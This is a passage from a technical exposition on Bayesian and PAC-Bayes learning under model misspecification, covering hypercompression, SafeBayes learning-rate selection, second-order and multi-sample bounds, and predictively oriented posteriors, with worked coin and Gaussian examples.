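The candidate models use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, and assume that the noise variance is the same for every observation. That assumption is correct in the control experiment, where the variance is 1/40. In the other experiment, a fair coin is flipped for each observation. If it lands heads, the inputs and the outcome are all zero; otherwise the inputs are random as before and the noise variance is 1/20. About half the points therefore lie exactly on the true regression line, and θ* has the four correct coefficients with a noise variance of 1/40.

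In the control experiment, the ordinary posterior performed very well. In the misspecified one, its squared error was about three times that of θ* until about 100 observations. It favoured models with far too many inputs and underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but much more slowly when there were 100 candidate inputs.

During the same period, it had lower predictive log loss than θ*. On one simulated sample, the accumulated lead exceeded 30 nats at about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, a lead of K nats or more over the parameter value that generated the data would have probability at most e^(−K), by Markov's inequality. For 30 nats that is about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead "hypercompression", because log loss also measures the length of a code for the data.

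A smaller invented example shows how both results can occur together. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At input 0 the outcome is exactly 0, and at input 1 it comes from N(0,1). The model is N(θx, σ²). The best single choice of parameters is θ = 0 and σ² = 0.5, with a risk of 1.072 nats. Suppose instead that σ² is fixed at 0.1 and q draws θ from N(0, 0.9). At input 0 every draw gives the same narrow forecast, which fits the noiseless outcomes well. At input 1 the draws give different forecasts, and their mixture is N(0,1), the true distribution. The predictive risk is 0.593 nats, but the inferential risk is 4.518 because each single draw gives a narrow forecast around the wrong value at input 1.

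The regression posterior has the same structure. Its predictive variance is small at the easy points, where the gain in log loss outweighs the loss elsewhere. For a single parameter value, log loss and squared error are linked:

L(θ) = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

Thus, at a given σ², a low L(θ) requires a low squared error. This does not hold for a mixture, which can have low predictive risk and still give a poor regression line. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) treats hypercompression as a practical problem because hypercompression indicates that the posterior is not concentrating near θ*. Hypercompression is an advantage for someone who wants low log loss on new data, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes for that purpose.

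It is less clear how common such failures are in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen deliberately chose a difficult design, and they leave open whether real data behave this way. The effect was smaller but still present when they added a little noise to the easy points. With one standard alternative prior, it appeared only after they raised the share of easy points.

### The mixability gap and SafeBayes

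Grünwald and van Ommen use the Jensen gap at each new observation, which they call the mixability gap, to measure how far the posterior is from being concentrated. They prove that if the model has countably many members and bounded density ratios, and the prior meets a mild condition, a learner who trusts the model should expect this gap to shrink at least as fast as (ln n)/n. A large running total of these gaps is therefore a warning that the model is wrong.

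The gap's total over all tosses matters more than its latest value. Suppose a learner predicts a fair coin but allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads. At any sample size, the posterior will probably give nearly all its weight to one of the two, and the current gap will then be tiny. But the counts of heads and tails are equal about 80 times in 10,000 tosses. Each time, the posterior returns to an even split and the next toss adds 0.223 nats to the total, so these tosses alone add about 18 nats. If the probability of heads were 0.8, the expected total would stay bounded however many tosses the learner saw.

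SafeBayes, an algorithm that Peter Grünwald proposed in 2012, uses this quantity to choose the learning rate β. It runs through the data once for each β on a grid, which in the main experiment had 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. Before each observation, it computes the Gibbs posterior from the earlier ones, then records the log loss on the new observation, averaged over single draws from that posterior. It chooses the β with the lowest total. This total estimates the inferential risk, averaged over sample sizes. Grünwald and van Ommen report that choosing β by the log loss of the averaged forecast instead would usually leave it close to 1, because that score rewards hypercompression.

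To see why a smaller β can help, replace the predictive loss by −(1/β)·ln E_q[p(x|θ)^β] and write δᵢ(β) for the gap between it and the average loss of single draws. The cancellation from the sequential guarantee still works, and the SafeBayes total equals

Σᵢ δᵢ(β) + min over q of { n·R̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r)/β }

Lowering β gives the prior penalty more weight, but for a fixed q it also shrinks the gap, which goes to zero as β goes to zero. SafeBayes is a method for finding the β that best balances the two. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) finds that the same gap underlies several other methods for setting learning rates, all of which are designed to keep the posterior concentrated.

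In the misspecified regression, SafeBayes consistently chose learning rates below 1 and quickly came close to θ*. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment, as expected when half the points carry little information. When the model was right, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. The available theory proves that an average of the successive posteriors converges to θ*, but it assumes bounded density ratios, and the regression violates that assumption.

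### Overfitting in noisy classification

For classification error there is now an exact account of what goes wrong at β = 1. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a learner who assumes that some classifier h gives the correct label, which noise then flips with an unknown probability. Their rule chooses q to minimise

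n·H₂(training error of q) + KL(q‖r)/β

where H₂(e) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability e, and the KL divergence is also in bits. At β = 1 the solution is the Bayesian posterior over classifiers, with the noise level set to the value that maximises the marginal likelihood.

Suppose that one classifier with substantial prior weight errs 10 per cent of the time. Describing its errors on the training set takes about H₂(0.1) = 0.469 bits per example. Suppose there are also infinitely many worse classifiers that each err 25 per cent of the time, independently of one another. Each fits all n labels with probability 0.75ⁿ, so among roughly (4/3)ⁿ of them, about one can be expected to have no training errors. If the prior declines slowly enough along the list, identifying that classifier takes about 0.415 bits per example. This is less than 0.469, so the rule puts its weight on a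 classifier that fits the sample by luck. More data do not help, because both description lengths grow in proportion to n.

Zhu and colleagues prove matching upper and lower limits for this kind of failure. When a classifier with 10 per cent error is available, their formula gives these worst-case errors as n grows with β fixed:

| Learning rate β | Limiting error of a random draw |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47.8% |
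| 1 | 27.8% |
| 0.5 | 16.6% |
| 0.2 | 12.2% |
| 0.1 | 11.0% |

No fixed β removes the excess error entirely, but the error shrinks towards zero if β does too as n grows, provided β falls more slowly than (ln n)/n. The best choice is about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and the excess error then shrinks at about the same rate. If β falls faster than 1/n, the posterior stays close to the prior and underfits.

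The failure at β = 1 also affects the full Bayesian posterior, which averages over the noise level instead of estimating it. The repair has been proved to work only for the original rule, and whether it works for the full posterior is an open problem. None of this contradicts the sequential guarantee, because the 27.8 per cent is the error of classifiers drawn one at a time. With the noise level as part of θ, the full posterior's predictive log loss, averaged over sample sizes, is still at most slightly above 0.469 bits, or 0.325 nats.

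### What a lower learning rate can change

A tempered posterior is a Gibbs posterior with β below 1. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that if the posterior concentrates, every β between two fixed positive limits gives practically the same forecasts as the maximum-likelihood value as the sample grows, even when the model is misspecified. In small samples β can matter. For example, after a short run of failures, maximum likelihood estimates the probability of success as zero, while any finite β gives a positive probability.

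The bell curves show how small β must be to change the predictive risk. With truth N(0,4), a very wide prior and 1,000 observations, the tempered posterior's variance is about 1/(1,000β), and the average risks in nats are:

| Learning rate β | Predictive risk | Inferential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.919 | 2.921 |
| 1/4 | 2.915 | 2.923 |
| 1/100 | 2.787 | 2.971 |
| 1/3,000 | 2.113 | 4.421 |

Jewson notes that many methods choose β to match the real sampling variation of the estimate. Here that gives β = 1/4, which corrects the intervals for θ* but barely changes the forecasts. SafeBayes would favour β = 1, where the inferential risk is lowest. The best β for forecasting is near 1/(3n), which is so small that the posterior never concentrates.

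Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, observed the same split in simulations. They left a relevant input out of a linear regression and chose β in several ways at sample sizes up to 5,000. With cross-validation on the predictive log loss, β fell towards zero at a rate of roughly 1/n, whereas with SafeBayes it settled near a constant. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that another criterion, a recently proposed check of the posterior's forecasts, cannot distinguish one value of β from another in the standard Gaussian linear model.

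Even a perfectly chosen β has limited power over the predictive risk. If β shrinks like c/n, the tempered posterior approaches

q(θ) ∝ r(θ)·e^(−c·L(θ))

so each parameter value's weight depends on its prior weight and its own loss, and not on how well it complements the others. Suppose that half the data come from N(−5,1) and half from N(5,1). The best single curve of width one, centred at zero, has a risk of 13.919 nats. With a normal prior, every tempered posterior over θ is a single hump, and the best such hump, centred at zero with variance 25, lowers the predictive risk to 3.048. An even split between θ = −5 and θ = 5 reaches 2.112, but θ = 0 has a lower individual loss than either of them, so under a normal prior centred at zero no choice of β produces that split.

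## Can a bound follow the predictive risk more closely?

A bound on P can favour parameter values that complement each other, like θ = −5 and θ = 5 in the even split, only if it scores several values together. Masegosa scores them in pairs, and Morningstar and colleagues score them in groups of any fixed size m.

### Subtracting a variance

The tangent proof of Jensen's inequality throws away the distance between the curve and its tangent. Masegosa's second-order bound keeps part of it. Write μ for p_q(x), the probability that the predictive distribution gives to x. By Taylor's theorem, for every positive y,

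−ln y = −ln μ − (y − μ)/μ + (y − μ)²/(2g²)

where g is some number between y and μ. Put y = p(x|θ) and average over θ drawn from q. The middle term vanishes, as before. We don't know g, but it cannot exceed p_max(x), the largest value of p(x|θ) over all θ. Replacing g by p_max(x) can only shrink the last term, so

−ln p_q(x) ≤ E_q[−ln p(x|θ)] − Var_q(p(x|θ)) / (2·p_max(x)²)

Averaging over the truth gives

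P(q) ≤ R(q) − V(q), where V(q) = E_ν[ Var_q(p(x|θ)) / (2·p_max(x)²) ]

The rough estimate of the Jensen gap had the squared mean in the denominator and could overshoot. With the squared maximum it cannot.

For an equal mixture of two coins with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the probability assigned to either outcome has variance 0.09 and maximum 0.8. V is then 0.09/(2 × 0.8²) = 0.070, which lowers the bound from 0.916 to 0.846 nats. The predictive risk P is 0.693 nats.

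The variance of p(x|θ) is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so

V(q) = E_ν E_{θ,θ'}[ (p(x|θ) − p(x|θ'))² ] / (4·p_max(x)²)

up to moving the denominator, which depends on x, inside the average over ν. V is zero when all the draws give the same forecast and grows as they disagree. Masegosa shows what happens without it. If we fit an ensemble of several networks by minimising the ordinary bound, an optimal solution is to make every member a copy of the single best network. With V subtracted, copies earn nothing and a member can pay for a somewhat higher loss of its own by differing from the rest.

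A learner who could minimise R − V exactly would predict at least as well as θ*. A point mass at θ* has no variance, so the minimum of R − V is at most L(θ*), and P is at most R − V for every q.

### How much the variance can buy

The correction V is small, at most 1/8 of a nat, because numbers between 0 and p_max(x) have a variance of at most p_max(x)²/4. For the even split between −5 and 5, with half the data from each of those two bell curves, R is 26.42 nats, the second-order bound is 26.35 and P is 2.11.

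Masegosa writes that with a second-order inequality "we will never end up in these extreme, no-model-averaging, solutions". That is too strong. Since R is linear in q and V is concave, R − V is convex, and a slope calculation like the one behind the ratio test shows that the point mass at θ* minimises it exactly when

L(θ) − L(θ*) ≥ E_ν[ (p(x|θ) − p(x|θ*))² / (2·p_max(x)²) ] for every θ

For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the left side is 0.555 and the right side is 0.281. The second-order bound, like R, is therefore smallest when all the weight is on 0.8, although the best forecast gives one sixth of the weight to 0.2. Mixing lowers the bound only if the true probability of heads is between about 0.40 and 0.60. At 0.55, minimizing the bound puts a quarter of the weight on 0.2, which reduces P from 0.847 to 0.708, close to the minimum of 0.688.

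For bell curves N(θ,1) with every centre θ allowed, mixing never brings the bound below its value at the best single centre, as long as the true distribution has finite variance. Spreading q around that centre with variance τ² raises R by τ²/2. The relative density e^(−(x−θ)²/2) changes by at most 0.607 per unit of θ, so V rises by at most 0.607²·τ²/2 = 0.184·τ², which is less than the rise in R.

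Masegosa nevertheless reports regression examples with fixed noise in which the fitted q spreads out. The programs may explain this. For regression, they replace p_max(x) with the larger of two sampled densities, raised by 0.1 on the log scale. At an observation far from both sampled curves, this replacement is tiny, so the correction is much larger than the one in the theorem.

A tighter correction exists. The distance from the curve to its tangent, divided by (y − μ)², falls as y increases, so its value at y = p_max(x) is a safe coefficient for every smaller y. Masegosa takes this refinement from Liao and Berg (2019). With m for p_max(x), the coefficient is

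h = (ln μ − ln m)/(m − μ)² + 1/(μ(m − μ))

In the coin example, h is 1.444 instead of 0.781, and the bound drops to 0.786. But h contains μ, which depends on q, so the corrected loss is no longer an average over pairs of parameter values. The PAC-Bayes step below needs such an average. Masegosa leaves a guarantee for the tighter version as an open problem and uses that version only as a training objective.

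Both versions need p_max(x) to be finite. In classification it is at most 1. For bell curves of unknown width it is infinite, so the correction disappears. Masegosa sets a lower limit on the width, which restores the theorem but not much of the correction. The correction shrinks with the square of the limit, so a minimum width of 0.01 makes it 10,000 times smaller than a minimum width of 1 would, for the same q. *Loss function based second-order Jensen inequality* (2021) restates the theorem for models in which p(x|θ) is finite for all x and θ. That condition is too weak as stated, since every bell curve of positive width satisfies it.

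### PAC-Bayes on pairs

R − V still contains the unknown truth. To bound it from data, Masegosa first rewrites it as an average over two independent draws θ and θ' from q. The square of an average is an average over independent pairs,

p_q(x)² = E_{θ,θ'}[ p(x|θ)·p(x|θ') ]

and so R(q) − V(q) is the expected value of the pair loss

−ln p(x|θ) − [ p(x|θ)² − p(x|θ)·p(x|θ') ] / (2·p_max(x)²)

If the coin lands heads, the loss is 0.223 for the pair (0.8, 0.8), 1.609 for (0.2, 0.2), −0.152 for (0.8, 0.2) and 1.703 for (0.2, 0.8). The average of these losses is 0.846, as expected.

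The PAC-Bayes proof does not care what a parameter is, so we can run it with the pair (θ, θ') as the parameter. The prior becomes r(θ)·r(θ') and the posterior q(θ)·q(θ'). The log ratio of two products is a sum, so the KL divergence doubles. Masegosa doubles the weight βn as well, which cancels the factor. With probability at least 1 − ξ, for all q at once,

P(q) ≤ R̂ₙ(q) − V̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r)/(βn) + ln(1/ξ)/(2βn) + ψ_pair

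Here V̂ₙ is the average of the variance term over the training data, and ψ_pair is the moment term for the pair loss at weight 2βn. Only the first three terms contain q, so the training objective is the usual one minus a variance.

### Averaging m draws inside the logarithm

The multi-sample bound needs no Taylor expansion and no maximum. Draw θ₁, …, θ_m independently from q, average their forecasts, and take the log loss of that average:

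P_m(q) = −E_ν E_{q^m}[ ln( (1/m)·Σⱼ p(x|θⱼ) ) ]

When m = 1, P_m(q) equals R(q). The average inside the logarithm has mean p_q(x), so Jensen's inequality gives P(q) ≤ P_m(q) for every m.

P_m never increases with m. Leaving out each of m independent draws from q in turn gives m smaller averages, and their mean is the average of all m draws. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the full average is at most the mean loss of the smaller ones. Each smaller average uses m − 1 independent draws from q, so P_m(q) ≤ P_{m−1}(q). Morningstar and colleagues adapt this argument from a 2015 paper by Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov on a different bound.

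Half the pairs drawn from the evenly weighted coins contain one of each and forecast heads with probability 0.5. The other half contain the same coin twice, so averaging does not lower their risk. P₂ is therefore halfway between R and P, at 0.805 nats. P₄ is 0.745 and P₈ is 0.717. When the members' forecasts differ only a little, averaging m draws closes a fraction 1 − 1/m of the Jensen gap, because the average has 1/m of the variance of a single draw.

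Large disagreements take longer. For the even split between −5 and 5, the averaged forecast fails badly whenever all m draws land on the wrong side, which happens with probability 2^(−m):

| Draws m | P_m of the even split | P_m of a point mass at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.42 | 13.92 |
| 2 | 14.27 | 13.92 |
| 4 | 5.22 | 13.92 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 13.92 |
| Limit | 2.11 | 13.92 |

Two draws are not quite enough to prefer the split to the single curve. Four are.

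We can also ask when P_m starts to favour mixing at all. Move a little weight t from θ* to some other θ, and let ρ = p(x|θ)/p(x|θ*). The slope of P_m at t = 0 is

−m · E_ν[ ln( 1 + (ρ − 1)/m ) ]

For m = 1 this slope is L(θ) − L(θ*), which is nonnegative. As m grows it approaches 1 − E_ν[ρ], the slope in the ratio test for P itself. For the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the slope towards 0.2 is still positive at m = 2 and turns negative at m = 3. With m = 4, the best q gives 7.6 per cent of the weight to 0.2 and has a predictive risk of 0.619, compared with 0.639 for the point mass and 0.611 for the ideal weight of one sixth. For the bell curves N(θ,1) with truth N(0,s²), a small spread lowers P_m exactly when s² > m/(m − 1). At s² = 4, m = 2 is enough, whereas the second-order bound is lowest at the point mass for every s².

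### PAC-Bayes on groups of m

The same substitution as for pairs now gives the guarantee. Treat the m-tuple (θ₁, …, θ_m) as one parameter, with prior r^m and posterior q^m. Since the draws are independent,

KL(q^m‖r^m) = m·KL(q‖r)

and Morningstar and colleagues use the weight βmn in place of βn to cancel the factor m. Write P̂_{m,n}(q) for P_m with the training average in place of the truth. With probability at least 1 − ξ, for all q at once,

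P(q) ≤ P̂_{m,n}(q) + KL(q‖r)/(βn) + ln(1/ξ)/(βmn) + ψ_m

The moment term is

ψ_m = (1/(βmn)) · ln E[ e^(βmn·Δ) ]

where Δ is the tuple's expected loss minus its training loss, and the expectation is over tuples from the prior and training sets from the truth. As with one draw, ψ_m does not depend on q. The theorem needs p(x|θ) to be positive and finite but sets no common ceiling on it, so bell curves of any width are allowed (though ψ_m may be infinite).

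For fixed m and β the learner minimises P̂_{m,n}(q) + KL(q‖r)/(βn), which at m = 1 is the ordinary PAC-Bayes objective.

The change to an existing program is small. A standard variational program draws m parameter values from q, computes ln p(x|θⱼ) for each, and averages these logarithms:

(1/m)·Σⱼ ln p(x|θⱼ) becomes ln( (1/m)·Σⱼ p(x|θⱼ) )

The code printed in Morningstar and colleagues' paper replaces a mean with a log-mean-exp function and leaves the draws, the network and the KL penalty unchanged.

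This one line changes how the gradient weights the draws. Under the mean of logs, every draw has weight 1/m, so an observation at 5 pulls a curve centred at −5 towards it even if another draw already fits that observation well. Under the log of the mean, draw j has weight p(x|θⱼ)/Σₖ p(x|θₖ), its share of the total probability. If another draw is already at 5, the curve at −5 has a share of about e^(−50), so the observation at 5 barely moves it and it can keep fitting the observations at −5.

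A finite m also has a practical advantage over targeting P̂ₙ. The logarithm of an average over m draws from q is a biased estimate of ln p_q(x), so using it to estimate P̂ₙ introduces bias. It gives an unbiased estimate of P̂_{m,n}, however, because P̂_{m,n} places the logarithm inside the average over tuples. A program can therefore train on small batches of data and fresh draws from q while still optimizing a quantity that the theorem covers.

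### The price of more draws

Raising m lowers P̂_{m,n}, but ψ_m changes too. To bound it, Morningstar and colleagues keep the sub-Gaussian assumption from the one-draw case, with variance factor s². They then use the fact that the logarithm of an average of m positive numbers lies between ln(largest) − ln m and ln(largest). So a tuple's centred log probability on an observation exceeds the largest of its members' centred log probabilities by at most ln m. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the m exponentials, and each of those has an expected value of at most e^(s²β²m²/2) at the weight βm that one observation carries. Collecting the factors over n observations and dividing the logarithm by βmn gives

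ψ_m ≤ ½·s²βm + (1 + 1/(βm))·ln m

At a fixed β, this ceiling grows linearly in m. With β proportional to 1/m, it grows only like ln m, but the weight on the KL penalty is then m times as large. The paper's main text attributes the linear growth to β proportional to 1/m, which contradicts this theorem in its appendix.

For the coins, s can be 0.693. At β = 1 the ceiling is 0.240 for one draw, 1.520 for two and 2.694 for four, while P_m is only 0.112 lower with two draws than with one, and 0.172 lower with four. Choosing the best β for the ceiling still leaves ln m + s·√(2 ln m), which for two draws is 1.51 nats, nearly seven times the Jensen gap of 0.223. The theorem therefore guarantees less as m grows here, even though the objective goes down. Morningstar and colleagues drop ψ_m when they place P̂_{m,n} below the one-draw objective in a chain of inequalities. This is harmless when comparing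 choices of q at a fixed m and β, but not when comparing values of m.

Bounded losses allow a better ceiling on ψ_m. If all the log losses lie in one interval of width B, so does the loss of any average of the forecasts. Hoeffding's lemma, which Germain and colleagues apply to a single draw, then applies to the whole tuple and gives ψ_m ≤ βmB²/8, with no ln m. For the pair loss of the second-order bound, whose range is 1.855 for the coins, the corresponding ceiling is 0.860·β.

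To see the totals, let the prior be the even split as well, so that the KL divergence of q = r is zero, and let n be large enough for the other sampling terms to vanish. The guaranteed risks in nats are:

| Bound | Without moment term | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order (m = 1) | 0.916 | 1.157 | 0.940 |
| Second-order | 0.846 | 1.706 | 0.932 |
| Multi-sample, m = 2 | 0.805 | 1.285 | 0.853 |
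| Multi-sample, m = 4 | 0.745 | 1.706 | 0.841 |
| Multi-sample, m = 8 | 0.717 | 2.639 | 0.909 |
| True predictive risk | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

At β = 1 the oldest bound gives the best guarantee, and the entries of 1.706 and above are vacuous because the loss on a toss can't exceed 1.609. At β = 0.1 using four draws gives the best guarantee.

With bounded losses and the best β, the terms added to P̂_{m,n} come to

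B·√( ( m·KL(q‖r) + ln(1/ξ) ) / (2n) )

which is the one-draw margin with the KL divergence multiplied by m. Take B = 2, a KL divergence of 50 nats and ξ = 0.05. With n = 10,000, the margin is 0.103 for one draw and 0.201 for four, so four draws give a better guarantee only if they lower the training term by about 0.1 nats. With n = 1,000,000 they need to lower it by only 0.01. A learner with more data can afford more draws, and for any fixed m the guarantee approaches P_m.

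Morningstar and colleagues expect m to be at most about 50 in most applications. They call m > 1 a stopgap because it improves the guarantee for a misspecified model but does not fix the misspecification. They recommend choosing β by cross-validation, although the theorem does not cover a β chosen from the training data.

### A similar formula with a different target

The 2015 paper by Burda and colleagues also puts an average of m draws inside a logarithm, and readers can easily confuse the two bounds. Theirs, the importance-weighted bound, concerns the marginal likelihood. For a parameter shared by all observations it reads

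−ln E_r[ p(x₁|θ) · … · p(xₙ|θ) ] ≤ −E_{q^m}[ ln( (1/m)·Σⱼ (r(θⱼ)/q(θⱼ)) · p(x₁|θⱼ) · … · p(xₙ|θⱼ) ) ]

The ratio of prior to posterior is inside the logarithm here, where it corrects for drawing from q instead of r. In the multi-sample bound, the ratio is outside that logarithm, in the KL penalty.

As m grows, the importance-weighted bound approaches the marginal likelihood, which doesn't depend on q, so any q that covers the prior's support ends up with the same score. For the recorded tosses (three heads and a tail), an even split and the Bayesian posterior both reach 2.911 nats for the four tosses together, although the split starts at 3.665 with one draw. The multi-sample objective at β = 1 still distinguishes the two, because it approaches P̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r)/n, which is 0.693 per toss for the split and 0.680 for the Bayesian posterior.

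Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues argued in 2018 that tightening a bound on the marginal likelihood need not help a learner find a good q. Morningstar and colleagues reply that this objection does not apply to their bound, because it targets the forecasts made with q. This answers the objection about the target, but Rainforth and colleagues also worried about noisy gradients at large m. That problem can arise in any method that averages many draws inside a logarithm, whatever its target.

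### Controlling the Jensen gap directly

A third approach keeps the standard bound on R and estimates the Jensen gap separately. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* does this for a finite list of models, with q as their weights. The models were fitted beforehand, without using the n observations.

Let J(q) = R(q) − P(q) be the true gap and Ĵₙ(q) = R̂ₙ(q) − P̂ₙ(q) the gap on the sample. If a PAC-Bayes theorem guarantees R(q) ≤ R̂ₙ(q) + ε, subtracting J(q) from both sides gives

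P(q) ≤ P̂ₙ(q) + ε + ( Ĵₙ(q) − J(q) )

The empirical predictive risk has replaced the empirical inferential risk, and what remains is the error in estimating the gap. For weights fixed in advance, this error is small with high probability, because sub-Gaussian losses imply a sub-Gaussian gap. The learner chooses the weights from the data, however, so the error has to be small for all weights at once. The paper adds an assumption for this purpose, that the largest total gap over all weights is itself sub-Gaussian, with variance factor n·s″. Its theorem, at β = 1 and per observation, is

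P(q) ≤ P̂ₙ(q) + KL(q‖r)/n + s²/2 + ln(1/ξ)/n + √( 2s″·ln(1/ξ)/n )

The extra assumption does not quite justify the last term, because it controls how far the largest gap deviates from its average, while the proof requires a bound on the largest value of Ĵₙ(q) − J(q). For the two coins, the largest sample gap is about 0.223 whether half or 60 per cent of the tosses are heads, but the gap at weights 16/17 and 1/17 changes with that proportion. A correct version would assume that the largest value of Ĵₙ(q) − J(q) is sub-Gaussian and add its mean, which is never negative, to the bound.

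The theorem's stated probability also needs correcting. The theorem combines two statements that can each fail with probability ξ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, not 1 − ξ. Lemire Paquin and colleagues, who convert a bound for the average parameter similarly, give each statement half of the failure probability. Doing the same here replaces ln(1/ξ) with ln(2/ξ), which loosens the bound only slightly.

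The converted bound has the same moment term, s²/2, as the standard bound. Unlike the multi-sample ceiling, this term does not grow as the objective approaches P̂ₙ.

The two coins show how well the direct approach can work when the model is simple. Let h be the share of heads in the sample, b the true probability and p the predictive probability of heads. Then

P(q) − P̂ₙ(q) = (h − b)·ln( p/(1 − p) )

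Since p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the logarithm is at most 1.386 in absolute value. With n = 10,000, h is within 0.0136 of b with probability at least 95 per cent, by Hoeffding's inequality. The empirical predictive risk is then within 0.019 nats of the true one for every q simultaneously, with no KL penalty and no moment term. P is therefore easy to estimate in this example, and ψ_m grows with m only because of the method of proof.

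## Which posterior minimises the predictive risk, and can it be computed?

The most direct way to lower the predictive risk is to minimise its empirical version, P̂ₙ(q), over all q without a penalty. Lindsay studied this problem, which statisticians call nonparametric maximum likelihood. It is convex, so a computer can usually solve it, but the solution often puts all its mass on a few isolated points.

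### Why the unpenalised solution is a few points

Lindsay's condition explains the isolated points. For a given q, define

D_q(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ p(xᵢ|θ)/p_q(xᵢ)

Under this condition, the best q can have weight only where D_q reaches its maximum of 1. For Gaussian likelihoods with standard deviation 1, D_q is a sum of n bumps, one centred on each observation. Such a sum has at most n peaks, so the best q has weight on at most n values of θ. With observations at −0.9 and 0.9, it puts all its weight on θ = 0. With observations at −2 and 2, it puts half on −1.999 and half on 1.999.

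These points describe uncertainty poorly. If the truth is N(0,4), the best mixing distribution is the smooth N(0,3), but the method returns isolated points at every sample size. It can also overfit. After one observation x₁, all the weight is on θ = x₁, and the training loss is 0.919 nats, the lowest possible with curves of width one. The expected loss on new data is 4.919 nats, while predicting from a N(0,1) prior without any data gives 2.266. If the model also leaves the width free, P̂ₙ has no lower bound, as we saw.

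### Moving the average inside the logarithm

The predictively oriented posterior of McLatchie and colleagues adds the usual penalty towards the prior. The Bayesian posterior, at β = 1, minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ E_q[ln p(xᵢ|θ)] + KL(q‖r)/(βn)

The predictively oriented posterior minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ ln E_q[p(xᵢ|θ)] + KL(q‖r)/(βn)

Only the position of the average over q changes. The definition allows any proper scoring rule, but log loss is the one that matters for P.

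Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives an equation for each minimiser. The Bayesian or Gibbs posterior satisfies

q(θ) ∝ r(θ)·exp( β Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ|θ) )

and the predictively oriented posterior satisfies

q(θ) ∝ r(θ)·exp( β Σᵢ p(xᵢ|θ)/p_q(xᵢ) )

The second equation has q on both sides, so it is a fixed-point equation and not a formula, but it shows how the predictively oriented posterior weights parameter values. An observation to which θ gives almost no probability adds roughly zero to the exponent, whereas in the Gibbs posterior that one observation can rule θ out. A parameter value gains most from observations that q as a whole predicts badly, so θ = −5 and θ = 5 can both keep their weight if each fits a different half of the data.

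The exponent equals βn·D_q(θ). As βn grows, the weight moves to the peaks of D_q, which recovers Lindsay's condition. For the learner who considers coins with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 and has seen three heads in four tosses, the odds in favour of 0.8 are 16 to 1 under the Bayesian posterior, 11 to 1 without a penalty, and 2.9 to 1 under the predictively oriented posterior at β = 1.

### What the theorems guarantee

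Write q̂ for the predictively oriented posterior and uₙ for the expected value, over data sets, of the largest error |P̂ₙ(q) − P(q)| among all q that have a density with respect to the prior. The central bound takes three steps. P(q̂) exceeds P̂ₙ(q̂) by at most the largest error. Adding the penalty to P̂ₙ(q̂) can only increase it, and gives the minimum of the objective. That minimum is no higher than the objective's value at any other q. Averaging over data sets gives, for every fixed q,

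E[P(q̂)] ≤ P(q) + KL(q‖r)/(βn) + uₙ

The right-hand side contains P(q), where the sequential guarantee for Bayes contained R(q). The learner therefore competes with the best mixture and not just with the best single parameter θ*. McLatchie and colleagues set βn to about √n/ln n. If uₙ is at most of order (ln n)/√n, they obtain these results for large n:

| Model | Expected divergence of the forecast from the truth |
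|---|---|
| Well-specified | At most order (ln n)/√n above that of the Gibbs posterior |
| Trivially misspecified | At most order (ln n)/√n above that of θ* |
| Non-trivially misspecified | At most order (ln n)/√n above that of the best mixture, and strictly below that of the Gibbs posterior |
| Convex recovery | At most order (ln n)/√n, so it tends to zero |

The best q must also have a finite KL divergence from the prior or, when the truth is a mixture of finitely many members, the prior must have enough weight near each of them. Under convex recovery and further conditions that make q identifiable from its forecasts, q̂ itself converges to the best q. With log loss, the proven rate for q̂ is only the square root of the rate for the forecasts.

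"Large n" matters for the strict advantage over the Gibbs posterior. Suppose exactly 70 per cent of the tosses land heads and the prior is an even split between 0.2 and 0.8. The predictive risks for a coin with that bias, in nats, are:

| Tosses | Learning rate β | Gibbs posterior | Predictively oriented posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.639 | 0.611 |
| 1,000 | 1/(√n·ln n) | 0.619 | 0.623 |
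| 100,000 | 1/(√n·ln n) | 0.639 | 0.612 |

With 1,000 tosses and the recommended learning rate, the Gibbs posterior forecasts slightly better than the predictively oriented posterior. The Gibbs posterior has not yet concentrated on 0.8, and the penalty still keeps the predictively oriented posterior too close to the even split.

For log loss, the bound gives no reason to choose such a small β, because no term in it grows with β. The recommendation comes from the proof for kernel scores, which measure how similar a forecast's simulated outcomes are to the real one. A kernel score of a mixture is exactly an average over pairs of parameter values, so the PAC-Bayes argument for pairs applies, and its moment term grows with β. For log loss, the proof must instead assume that uₙ is small, because the logarithm of a mixture is not an average over groups of any fixed size.

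This assumption is demanding. For bell curves with a normal prior on the centre, if q is concentrated near some distant θ, the error P̂ₙ(q) − P(q) grows in proportion to θ times the error of the sample mean. Since θ can be arbitrarily large, uₙ is infinite for every n, even if the model is well-specified. Restricting the centres to a bounded interval removes this problem. McLatchie and colleagues say that bounded scores always satisfy the assumption at the rate (ln n)/√n, but this can fail for a model flexible enough to fit any labelling of the training set. The proof also relies mainly on this assumption. If uₙ is small, the same bound holds with no penalty, since uniform convergence already rules out serious overfitting.

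### Calibration

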